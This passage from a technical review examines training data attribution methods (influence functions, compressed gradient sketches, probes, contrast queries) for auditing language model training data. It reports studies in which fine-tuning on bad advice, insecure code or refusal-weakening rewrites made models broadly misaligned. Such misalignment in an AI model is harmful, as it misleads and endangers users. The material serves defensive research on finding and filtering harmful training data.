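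That is the same weak match as in the rare-example calculation, where random projection needed about 11,000 numbers to rank it above a million unrelated examples. Dropping four fifths of the neutral tokens from both texts would raise the cosine to 0.21 and reduce the requirement to about 640 numbers. An auditor who can't change the stored sketches could drop those tokens from the query alone, which would raise the cosine to about 0.10 and reduce the requirement to about 2,700 numbers.

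### A safety audit at larger scale

Planted examples are less practical for very large models. Li, Le and colleagues include a safety-auditing case study of LoRIF in a qualitative appendix, along with a broader check of the training examples it retrieves. A case study can illustrate what an auditor might find, but measuring how often a method misses harmful examples requires a dataset with a known number of them.

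In the broader check, the language model that rated relevance also compared LoRIF's top result with LoGra's. On OLMo, it chose LoRIF's result for 35% of queries and LoGra's for 8%, and rated the rest as ties. On Apertus, the figures were 41% and 9%.

These results favour LoRIF for general retrieval but are weak evidence about rare harm. The queries came from a general fine-tuning dataset, and the judge was given at most 2,000 characters of each text, so a harmful passage further into a long document could not affect its judgement. LoRIF also used both a larger projection than LoGra and low-rank compression, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

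### Which harmful examples do the most damage

Some audits look for the examples that matter most in data already known to be harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied this for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow flawed data can cause. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and repeated the experiment with bad advice about cars and education. Every training example was bad advice, so harmful examples were not rare.

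To build the query, they asked the misaligned model 44 questions and sampled ten answers to each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They subtracted the question's average score from each answer's score and weighted that answer's gradient by the result. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore get weights with opposite signs, so features common to both, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel. This removes some of the dilution from neutral words.

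They scored the training examples in two ways. One used EK-FAC's curvature correction, and the other used the cosine between adapter gradients after a random projection to 256 dimensions per module. In a model with 200 adapted modules, that would come to about 51,000 numbers per example. They then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained the model 12 times with different random seeds:

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Share of misaligned answers |
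|---|---|
| Random | about 45%, the same as with all the data |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence scores therefore captured differences that WildGuard's harmfulness scores mostly missed. EK-FAC did slightly better than cosine. Paulo and colleagues did not vary the sketch size, so it is unclear whether longer sketches would have ranked the examples better.

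The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time. Training on the most influential group produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and training on the least influential group produced a rate about 20 points below it. Between these groups, the rate showed a clear downward trend as influence decreased, though it did not fall at every step.

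Models trained only on the least influential fifth of examples still became misaligned, so a low influence score did not mean that an example was safe. Removing the most influential fifth from the full dataset lowered the rate of misalignment by only five points. An auditor could use the ranking to decide what to remove first, but removing only the highest-ranked examples would leave most of the misalignment.

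The content classifier WildGuard is much better than EK-FAC at a different task, separating bad advice from good. On an equal mixture of the two, WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171. If those figures held in a dataset with a million harmless examples, each harmful example would rank below an average of 200 harmless ones under WildGuard and about 83,000 under EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

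*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports less favourable results for attribution. It tested methods on a mix of harmless data and data that causes emergent misalignment. A language-model judge did best, followed by a probe (a simple classifier). The two studies are compatible. Reading the text may be the best way to find harmful examples that differ visibly from harmless ones. But when all the examples are bad advice, the text is less useful for identifying which ones matter, and gradients can add information.

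Paulo and colleagues repeated the cosine test on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing the most influential fifth left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. The gap was sometimes smaller than for OLMo, but for most models it was larger than the gap from WildGuard's scores. (*Concept Influence* reports similar filtering tests on four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B.)

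Broadly the same examples came out as harmful for each model, but the most influential examples differed. Influence scores from one model also worked on others, though less well than each model's own scores. This is a drawback for auditors who want to save computation by taking gradients from a smaller proxy model, and a larger sketch would not fix it. A proxy built from the audited model's own weights might work better, but Paulo and colleagues did not test one.

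All these methods score examples one at a time, which works best when a limited number of examples cause the behaviour. The Alignment Forum post found that for most of the other behaviours it examined, no method did better than removing documents at random. One was a model's habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% that attribution ranked highest did not make the habit less common. Harm can also depend on how examples combine. Paulo and colleagues cite Askin and colleagues (2026), who studied a more artificial setting and argue that the effect of harmful examples depends on the structure of the dataset and on how hard the tasks are for the model.

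## Telling apart examples that differ only in meaning

Insecure code can share almost every word with secure code, and a dangerous instruction can differ from a safe one by a single "not". An attribution method can fail to separate such examples for three reasons:

- The query does not isolate the meaning the auditor cares about.
- The training example's gradient does not encode that meaning.
- The gradient encodes it, but the sketch loses it.

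A longer or better sketch helps only when the current sketch has lost information that the full gradient contains. Suppose gradients have one direction for wording and another for meaning, and a query of length 1 has a component of 0.995 along wording and 0.1 along meaning. Training example A shares some of the query's wording but not its meaning, with components of 0.3 and 0. Example B has the same meaning in different words, with components of 0 and 0.5. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.05, so the wrong example ranks first even with exact gradients. A better query would fix this. If the model had already learned what B teaches, however, B's gradient might have no component along meaning, and no query could find it. B would also be impossible to find if the sketch discarded the meaning direction, but a better sketch could then recover the information from the full gradient.

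### Removing a pattern and retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers need to know which training examples taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues studied grammatical patterns and facts, which are easier to remove from a dataset than harmful ideas. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences containing a given pattern or fact. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each of these, they counted how many of the ten training sentences ranked highest by the attribution method came from the removed set.

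Their largest model has 356 million parameters and learned from 5.6 billion tokens. They searched 5 million training sentences, using a 64 × 64 sketch for each weight matrix, or about 393,000 numbers per sentence for the whole model. All scores were cosines. The last three columns show precision at 10, using a contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences:

| Correct / incorrect sentence | Accuracy with / without the removed text | No curvature | TrackStar | K-FAC |
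|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% / 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% / 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% / 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% / 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, precision was at most 35% for this model and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, and K-FAC was close behind.

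Some of these figures probably understate how well attribution works. In a hand check, only 62% of the sentences that the filter for the "Which girls" pattern caught had the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it. For facts, a retrieved sentence counted as correct only if it named both entities, although the filter had also removed many sentences that named just one.

The choice of fact queries is noisy too. The Wikipedia models got 261 facts right before filtering and wrong after it, which qualified those facts as queries, but another 158 went from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about Warsaw, for example, makes it a weaker distractor in questions about other capitals. Random differences between training runs could also explain many of the changes, in which case some of the 261 facts didn't depend on the removed text.

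They did not vary the sketch size, so the table cannot show how much precision a longer sketch would recover.

### Keyword search and the meaning of a miss

Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on reflexives such as "himself". It roughly matched the best attribution method on the "Which girls" pattern and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

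The perfect score comes largely from the test's design. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so keyword search ranks sentences containing "himself" first, and the filter had removed sentences by looking for those same words. In the "anymore" example, however, the differing word is "not", which appears in many irrelevant sentences. An auditor should use keyword search when a single known word identifies the target, but a harmful meaning seldom has such a word.

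Attribution scores low on reflexives because it often ranks other sentences higher, but those sentences may still have taught the model something relevant. Many of the apparent misses in the study contained part of the pattern. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links "boy" to a masculine pronoun.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such sentences matter. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, ranked the rest by influence on the model's preference for correct sentences, removed the top 60,000, and retrained from scratch. For every pattern in every model, accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra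 drop was 12 percentage points.

Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on another pattern by only 0.3. Sentences that contained the pattern made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the full ranking, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns.

So a method that correctly finds what shaped a model may score poorly when researchers count only exact examples. But the experiment removed 2.5% of the data at once, so it doesn't show that each removed sentence mattered. Dai and colleagues also note that their filters may have missed some direct examples. In a safety audit, text that contributes to a harmful behaviour may not contain that behaviour, so a reviewer could dismiss it as a false alarm.

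The results for facts were similar. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences named only one of the two entities, while 19% named both. Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22% and overlapped with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

### Contrast scores

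The contrast score is a training sentence's influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Because influence is linear in the query, the contrast score equals the influence computed with the difference between the two scaled query gradients as a single query.

In the example with wording and meaning, suppose the incorrect sentence has components of 0.995 along wording and −0.1 along meaning. Subtracting its query from the correct sentence's query leaves 0 along wording and 0.2 along meaning. Example A now scores 0 and example B scores 0.10, so B correctly ranks above A. The noise from random projection shrinks along with the query, because both queries pass through the same projection.

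Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was nearly as precise as using the contrast for the "There are few cars" pattern, the "Which girls" pattern and facts. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the contrast did much better than either sentence alone. This is probably because "There are few" makes up much of a short sentence and strongly affects its gradient, while most of the gradient of "The boy hurt himself" has to do with boys and injuries. The large gain from contrast shows that the query was part of the problem for reflexives and words like "anymore", and that the sketches had kept at least some of the relevant difference.

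Even with contrast, precision on reflexives was only 30%. The shortfall could come from the gradients or from the sketches, since two-sided projection is noisiest when two texts share the same context. It could also reflect real indirect influence of the kind Dai and colleagues found.

An auditor can use contrast only with a suitable counterpart to the example. For insecure code, a secure version of the same program would work well. For a harmful answer, an answer with the same topic and tone and a similar length, but with the harmful advice changed, would isolate the harm better than the obvious choice, a refusal. A refusal differs from the harmful answer in almost every word, so the contrast would mostly find examples of the refusal style. The auditor has to know what is wrong with the harmful answer before writing the closer counterpart.

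### Three ways to compress the same scores

Sindlinger and colleagues describe their version of K-FAC as adapted to compressed gradients, but they estimated its input-side and output-side matrices at full size. They compared three ways of applying the curvature correction:

- **Query batching** uses full training gradients and compresses each corrected query gradient to rank 32.
- **Whiten, then project** corrects each full gradient and then compresses it with a two-sided random projection.
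- **One-step projection** multiplies the correction matrices by the projection matrices in advance, so the program never builds the full corrected gradient.

The last two methods differ only in damping if they use the same random matrices. When whitening comes first, the program can damp the layer's combined curvature, while the one-step version has to damp the input and output sides separately. The two methods' rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 on the four patterns. These correlations are reassuring about the damping shortcut, but we can learn little from them about the error from projection, because both methods project.

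Query batching agreed with the other two much less, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. It never had the best precision at 10, but it was at most 6 points below the best method on any pattern. Both results are possible because the researchers calculated the correlations only among sentences containing the pattern. Any of those sentences counts as correct, so reordering them need not affect precision. The order would matter to an auditor deciding which harmful examples to remove first.

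The disagreement could come from the rank-32 approximation or from random projection, but projection seems more likely. The query sentences are short, so their gradients have low rank before the curvature correction, and Grosse and colleagues found that rank 32 caused negligible error in a much larger model. Correlations between the scores themselves, rather than their order, were 0.55 to 0.85. If projection noise caused all of the disagreement, it would account for 28% to 70% of the variance in the projected scores among these sentences.

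The comparison can't settle this, because Sindlinger and colleagues did not score an uncompressed version. Two compressed methods can agree because they make the same error, and when they disagree, telling which is more accurate requires an exact score.

The comparison with query batching also used only 16 queries per pattern, with 500,000 candidate sentences. A 6-point difference in precision is about 10 of the 160 retrieved sentences. If precision varies between queries with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 16 queries has a standard error of 7.5 points. Using the same queries for each method makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but it could still miss a moderate difference. Sindlinger and colleagues treat the comparison as a rough indication of how the methods relate and do not rank them. It can rule out a collapse in precision, and it gives good reason to suspect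 that the methods order matching sentences differently.

They compared the two projection methods on all the queries, again with 500,000 candidates:

| Method | There are few | anymore | Which girls | himself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, whiten then project | 90.0% | 48.8% | 48.1% | 37.3% |
| K-FAC, whiten then project | 88.8% | 49.1% | 48.1% | 37.6% |
| K-FAC, one step | 86.5% | 49.4% | 46.8% | 33.6% |

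EK-FAC's more accurate eigenvalues made almost no difference. The one-step method lost 4 points on reflexives and less elsewhere. The choice of queries mattered more. When Sindlinger and colleagues used a length-adjusted measure to decide which reflexive queries the models had learned, K-FAC's precision in the main test rose from 30% to 46%.

### Tracing facts in pretraining data

Keyword search had already beaten gradients on facts in 2024, at a much larger scale. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 5,415 facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and, separately, the 365 million web passages used to train the model. On average, 2.5 of the Wikipedia sentences stated each fact. Recall is the share of facts stated by at least one of the top ten results. For web text, another model judged whether a passage stated the fact. Tail-patch scores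 are again the average gain in probability after one training step on a retrieved text.

| Method | Wikipedia: recall | Wikipedia: tail-patch | Web text: recall | Web text: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 77% | 0.41% | 85% | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 79% | 0.31% | 83% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% | 52% | 2.11% |

TrackStar was clearly worse than keyword search at finding statements of a fact, but the texts it found raised the probability of the correct answer two to three times as much. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised that probability by only 0.52%. This measure, the tail-patch score, somewhat favours gradient methods because gradient similarity approximates the effect of a single training step.

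Recall fell short partly because all questions about the same relation, such as which country a place is in, used the same template, and texts resembling the template ranked highly. TrackStar reduces the weight of directions that many queries share, which raised recall on Wikipedia from 41% to 50%. This is a rough substitute for contrast when an auditor has many queries in the same format but no matched incorrect answers. It could also suppress the harmful meaning itself if every query is about the same harm.

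The gradients contributed as well. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned common facts early in training, so passages stating those facts had small or uninformative gradients by the end of training. Other texts influenced the answer without stating it. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was about a different Alemayehu, which may have supported a guess based on the name. Repetition also distorted the rankings. When the model wrongly gave "English" as the language of the French word "Présent", one of the top results was a page that repeated "this entry is only available in" followed by a list of languages. The gradients of repeated sentences add up in the same direction, while those of varied text partly cancel, so even cosine similarity can favour repetition.

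This study did vary sketch size, and longer sketches improved both recall-type measures and tail-patch scores. The gains had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers per example for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose sketches of the web passages already took up 87 terabytes. A longer sketch would therefore probably help the largest model more than the smaller ones, which were worse at finding statements of facts even though their scores had nearly stopped improving.

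The study also shows that a small test can be misleading. Chang and colleagues measured the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result. *TRAK* scored 0.401, close to its published result, when each search covered only about 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it covered all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute most of the failure to the type of gradient *TRAK* uses and to its lack of length scaling, problems that a test with a few hundred distractors would not have revealed.

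### Using a trait as the query

*Concept Influence*, released in February 2026, changes the query more radically. It starts from a direction v in the model's internal state that represents a trait, such as "evil", rather than from the loss on a particular answer, whose many neutral words can dominate the gradient. If a is the internal state at one layer, the query gradient is the gradient of v·a with respect to the model's parameters. The method then applies the usual curvature correction and compares the result with the training gradients.

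In one example, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers grouped the training texts with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal states into more interpretable features, to summarise which kinds of text had the most influence. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highly. Concept Influence instead favoured groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, whose influence came mostly from the harmful half of the data. This was a single answer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

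The query is the most plausible cause of the generic matches. Sketching can't have caused them, because neither method used random projection. Both used EK-FAC, with curvature matrices estimated from 5,000 examples, and compared full gradients for the self-attention layers. The only reduction was to leave out the MLP layers to save memory, and in preliminary tests self-attention layers alone performed about as well as a mixture of the two.

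Retraining tests gave broader evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. They then removed the examples ranked as most influential on the "evil" trait and retrained. Ranking by Concept Influence reduced the trait most on all four datasets. It also beat ordinary influence functions at reducing sycophancy, although a simpler method did better on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Half of each dataset was harmful, so these tests don't show how well the method finds rare harmful examples.

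The simpler methods are probes, which compare v directly with the model's internal state on each training example and need no parameter gradients. The fastest probe processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, about 20 times as long, even without counting the time needed to estimate curvature. A slower probe, which took 142 seconds, also generates the model's own answer to each prompt and measures how far the training answer differs from it along v. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, so it was no faster than ordinary influence functions.

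Probes worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour being tested, but the fastest one sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics. Probes detect examples that already express a trait, and a wrong sum doesn't look "evil", even if training on many of them makes a model behave badly. A gradient can reflect what an example would teach. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, where 2–3% of the text was toxic, the fastest probe gave the best overall results. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on the full dataset (67), and an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

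Any method of this kind depends on how well its target represents the behaviour. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) replaced the query with a linear model that predicts refusals from 75 interpretable features. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the linear model classified 69.6% correctly, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it classified 63.9% correctly, compared with a baseline of 50%. Because the linear model only partly explains the refusals, a training example could strongly affect it but have little effect on the refusals themselves.

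An auditor could use a trait query with stored sketches by projecting the query's gradient the same way as the training gradients. The trait direction for Qwen is at layer 20, and parameters in later layers can't affect it, so the query gradient is zero there. With a separate sketch for each layer, the auditor could leave those later layers out of both the dot product and the length used for cosine similarity. A single sketch of the whole model would mix them in and add noise to every score.

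## How to check a sketch before relying on it

Settings that work well for one model may work badly for another. Wang, Deng and colleagues varied the settings of common attribution methods on three combinations of model and data. In one case, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Taking gradients from the model after five passes over the data gave the best LDS for handwritten digits but did poorly for photographs. An auditor therefore has to test a sketch on the model and data being audited. The checks that take the least compute reuse the stored sketches, and those that take the most require retraining.

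### Damping first, then sketch size

Hu, Hu and colleagues propose a procedure with two steps:

1. Take a small validation set and a long sketch. Try a range of values of λ and keep the one that does best on the task.
2. Fix that λ and lengthen the sketch until m is 10 to 100 times the effective dimension.

λ comes first because the effective dimension depends on it. For unit gradients the effective dimension is at most 1/λ, so λ = 0.01 calls for an m of no more than 1,000 to 10,000, while λ = 0.001 may call for ten times as much. Choosing λ by how closely the sketched scores match exact ones would be a mistake, because strong damping can improve that match while making attribution worse.

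Hu, Hu and colleagues used the LDS as their validation measure, but rare examples barely affect it. An auditor looking for rare harm should instead choose the λ that ranks as many known harmful examples as possible near the top, and set others aside for later tests.

An effective dimension calculated from sketches is too low because sketching adds damping. If the true value is near 1,000, sketches of m = 4,096 numbers give about 800. The ratio of the sketched value to m shows how much damping the sketch adds. Here the ratio is 0.195, so the actual damping is λ/(1 − 0.195), or about 1.24λ.

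The multiple of 10 to 100 comes from tests on small image models. It is a reasonable starting point for a language model, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a million examples or for a query unlike the training data.

### Redrawing the projection

An auditor can sketch the same gradients again with a new random projection and compare the two sets of scores. For plain cosines, each score is the exact score plus independent noise, so if the two sets have a correlation of r, each has a correlation of about √r with the exact scores. For example, a correlation of 0.81 between the two sets implies a correlation of about 0.9 with the exact scores.

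With a dense projection, this check needs no new gradients, because the two halves of a 4,096-number sketch are independent sketches of 2,048 numbers each. If scores from the two halves have a correlation of r, scores from the full sketch have a correlation of √(2r/(1 + r)) with the exact scores. For example, when r is 0.5, the full sketch's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the exact scores.

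Two rankings can agree well overall but disagree about the top items. Habibi and colleagues estimated the weights of 75 features from different samples of 2,000 prompts. The weight vectors had pairwise cosines of about 0.8, yet any two samples shared only two to four of their top five features. The study resampled prompts rather than projections, but auditors should expect the same pattern when projections are resampled, and should compare the top of each list directly. By contrast, in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces interpretable parts of language models to training data, the top-ranked examples stayed highly consistent across random seeds.

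If draws agree on a ranking, the ranking is repeatable but can still be wrong. Every draw adds about the same extra damping, and rank-1 compression tends to drop the same weak passage whichever draw it follows. Matches based on format also recur, because they are in the gradients themselves.

If the audit uses answers sampled from the model, the auditor should also resample the answers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested attribution for models trained by reinforcement learning. For one trained model, gradient direction separated the relevant answers with an AUC of 0.624, but on a fresh set of answers from the same model, the AUC was 0.526, not clearly better than chance.

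### Varying the sketch size

With dense projections, the auditor can also test smaller sizes by using only the first 1,024 or 2,048 stored numbers, without recomputing anything. If the scores include a curvature correction, the auditor has to retune λ at each size, or a longer sketch may look worse than it is.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* includes a sweep on a classifier with 200 parameters. The sweep reports the ratio of weak true matches (the 5th percentile of examples' influence on their own predictions) to strong unrelated scores (the 95th percentile). A ratio above 1 means the true matches are clearly separated from the unrelated scores.

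| Sketch size as a share of the parameters | Weakest matches ÷ strongest unrelated scores |
|---|---|
| No projection | 1.49 |
| 75% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.42 |

An auditor can calculate the same ratio for known harmful examples but needs a stricter cut-off than the 95th percentile, because 50,000 unrelated examples in a dataset of a million score above it.

If results keep improving as the sketch length m grows, the sketch is too short. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the results can also look flat when every sketch tested is far too short. For example, a match with a cosine of 0.05 among a million unrelated examples reaches the top ten 0.4% of the time at m = 1,024 and 2% of the time at m = 2,048. A sweep that stopped at m = 2,048 would look flat at nearly zero, although a much longer sketch would find the match.

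An auditor can measure compression error directly by comparing sketched scores with exact ones on a few thousand examples. Storage isn't a problem, because the program can compute each full gradient, score it and discard it. For plain dot products with a dense random projection, the typical error found this way also applies to rare examples, because the noise doesn't depend on rarity. If the compression is low-rank and fitted to the data, the error on a random sample is a poor guide to the error on rare examples, so the auditor has to include some rare examples deliberately.

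### Planting known harmful examples

The most direct test is to add known harmful examples to the data and count how many the sketch retrieves. Suppose an auditor plants 30 and finds them all in the part of the ranking that reviewers will read. If the true miss rate were 9.5%, this would happen 5% of the time, since 0.905³⁰ is 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate for examples like these is below about 10%. With one miss in 30, the limit rises to 15%. Lowering the limit below 1% takes 299 examples with no misses.

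The words "examples like these" carry most of the weight. Thirty paraphrases of one text count as little more than one example, and success with crude threats says nothing about subtly insecure code. Several details of the design can also make the test too easy:

- **Group size.** If real harm might appear in only ten examples, planting 30 of the same kind gives their shared direction three times the energy, and low-rank compression is more likely to keep it. Small groups of several different kinds are a fairer test.
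- **Timing.** A model usually has a higher loss on text it hasn't trained on, so examples added only after training tend to have longer gradients and rank higher by dot product. It's better to plant them before training.
- **Tuning.** Examples that the auditor used to choose λ can't also give a fair estimate of the miss rate.

If a sketch fails to find planted examples, the reason may also be that the model learned nothing from them. Retraining without the examples, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with grammatical patterns, can confirm that it did learn from them. This works only if a filter can isolate the property being tested and the model learns that property from specific examples rather than from interactions among many.

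Finding harmful examples and reducing their effect can also come apart. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest before retraining:

| Method | Risky examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
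|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal states | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

A method that compares internal states found slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. EK-FAC compares full training gradients, so its weak result can't be due to a gradient sketch. The only way to tell whether a poor result comes from the sketch is to test an uncompressed method on the same planted examples.

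### Using the sketch only to make a shortlist

A sketch too noisy to give a final ranking can still narrow the search if m is large enough to separate strong influences from weak ones.

Take the match with a cosine of 0.05 among a million unrelated examples again. At m = 4,096, its score is on average 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Reaching the top ten takes about 4.3 standard deviations, but reaching the top 1% takes only 2.3. The table shows how often the match makes the shortlist:

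| Shortlist | m = 2,048 | m = 4,096 | m = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| Top 1,000 (0.1%) | 20% | 54% | 92% |
| Top 10,000 (1%) | 47% | 81% | 99% |
| Top 50,000 (5%) | 73% | 94% | 99.8% |

The auditor then recomputes full gradients for the shortlist and scores them exactly. If the shortlist is the top 1%, this takes about a hundredth of the compute of a pass over the whole dataset. The unrelated examples now score zero, and the match ranks first.

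A 19% chance of missing the match is too high to support a claim that nothing harmful is present. If there were ten such matches with independent errors, about eight would make the top 1%, but all ten would only 12% of the time. A second independent projection greatly reduces this risk. Averaging the two scores is equivalent to using m = 8,192, which puts a single match in the top 1% in 99% of cases. Merging two separate shortlists would catch it 96% of the time and leave up to twice as many examples to rescore.

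These figures assume that the other gradients are unrelated to the query, which is often false. Suppose 20,000 harmless examples share the query's format and have cosines of 0.1 with it. They would fill nearly all of the top 10,000, and the match's chance of making the shortlist would fall from 81% to less than 0.1%. Exact scoring can't recover an example that isn't on the shortlist, so the auditor has to remove the effect of format from the query before making the shortlist, for instance with a contrast.

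*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) shortlists a query's nearest neighbours among the training images, then runs a slower attribution method on 10,000 candidates instead of 100,000. This cuts the time per query from 2 hours to 15 minutes. It works only if the influential images are among the nearest neighbours, and a similar shortlist of text could miss harmful examples that look nothing like the query.

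Software for searching sketches can introduce its own misses. The Bergson library from Quirke and colleagues offers both an exact search and a faster approximate one. A million sketches of 4,096 numbers each take only about 8 gigabytes, so there is little reason to use the approximate search for an audit of that size.

### Avoiding lossy storage

An auditor who can fix the queries in advance can use Bergson's streaming mode, which stores no training gradients. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) identifies computing the training gradients as the main bottleneck for influence functions on language models. This step takes about as much compute for one query as for a hundred, so it makes sense to batch as many queries as possible into each pass.

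Memory limits the size of a batch. At 14 gigabytes per gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model, 100 uncompressed queries take 1.4 terabytes. Bergson can average the gradients of several queries. If the 100 queries cover five behaviours, storing one average per behaviour takes 70 gigabytes, but the auditor can't tell from the scores which answer a training example affected. The auditor could instead store a low-rank approximation of each query's gradient, as Grosse and colleagues did.

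An auditor can also collect gradients during training, when the program computes them anyway. Quirke and colleagues estimate that this slows training by about 17%. However, those gradients come from the model at each training step, while influence functions use gradients from the final model. An auditor who wants to keep the training gradients still has to compress them.

Streaming removes the compression error but leaves the errors of the influence formula. Differentiating through the training run, as MAGIC does, avoids the sketch and most of the formula's assumptions. In Bergson's small test, it predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly. In January 2025, *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* called this approach impractical for large language models, but Quirke and colleagues have since used it on a 7-billion-parameter model by training only low-rank adapters.

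Working backwards through training requires the model's state at every step, and saving all of those states would take too much space. For a run of N steps, the original algorithm saves about log N states and recomputes the others, so its total computation grows as N log N. Bergson adds a version that saves about √N states, and its computation grows only as N. For 10,000 steps, √N is 100 and log₂ N is about 13, so the new version uses more disk space to avoid much of the recomputation.

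Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to full differentiation that the budget allows. They recommend stored gradients when there are many queries and suggest full differentiation for the most demanding safety filtering. An auditor who has only a model's final weights can use full differentiation only for fine-tuning they run themselves.

The biosecurity test by Quirke and colleagues gives some support for this advice, since removing the tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss about twenty times as much as removing random ones (0.062 against 0.003). But they didn't run the same test with a sketch-based method, so it is unknown whether one would have done as well with much less compute.

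### Whether scores predict the effect of changing the data

An influence score estimates what happens when an example's weight changes slightly. Auditors usually want to know what happens when they remove or correct it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples with the most positive and most negative influence on a behaviour, took 2.5% of the data from each end, and retrained after one of these changes:

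- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight
- rewriting the responses to encourage the behaviour
- rewriting the responses to discourage it.

For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples, keeping the training order fixed. The main behaviour tested was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting or reweighting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them worked much better. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 47% to 60% after rewriting the most positive examples and to 63% after rewriting the most negative ones. Rewriting random examples raised it to 50%.

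They repeated the experiment for refusing harmful requests. The table shows the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the unmodified model scored 0.841:

| Change | Most positive influence | Most negative influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
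| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the most positive examples, which supposedly support refusal, slightly lowered the model's score, though it should have made the model safer. Deleting them did less harm than deleting random examples. Only rewriting them to discourage refusal had a large effect, clearly larger than that of rewriting random examples. That advantage varied by benchmark. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, rewriting gave 0.334 for the most positive examples and 0.346 for random ones.

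Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an example changes its gradient, so the influence score doesn't predict the effect of rewriting. Because rewriting worked, the scores can locate examples where a different response would matter, but this doesn't validate them as estimates of what removal would do. An auditor who plans to delete data should therefore test deletion, with a random control and several training seeds.

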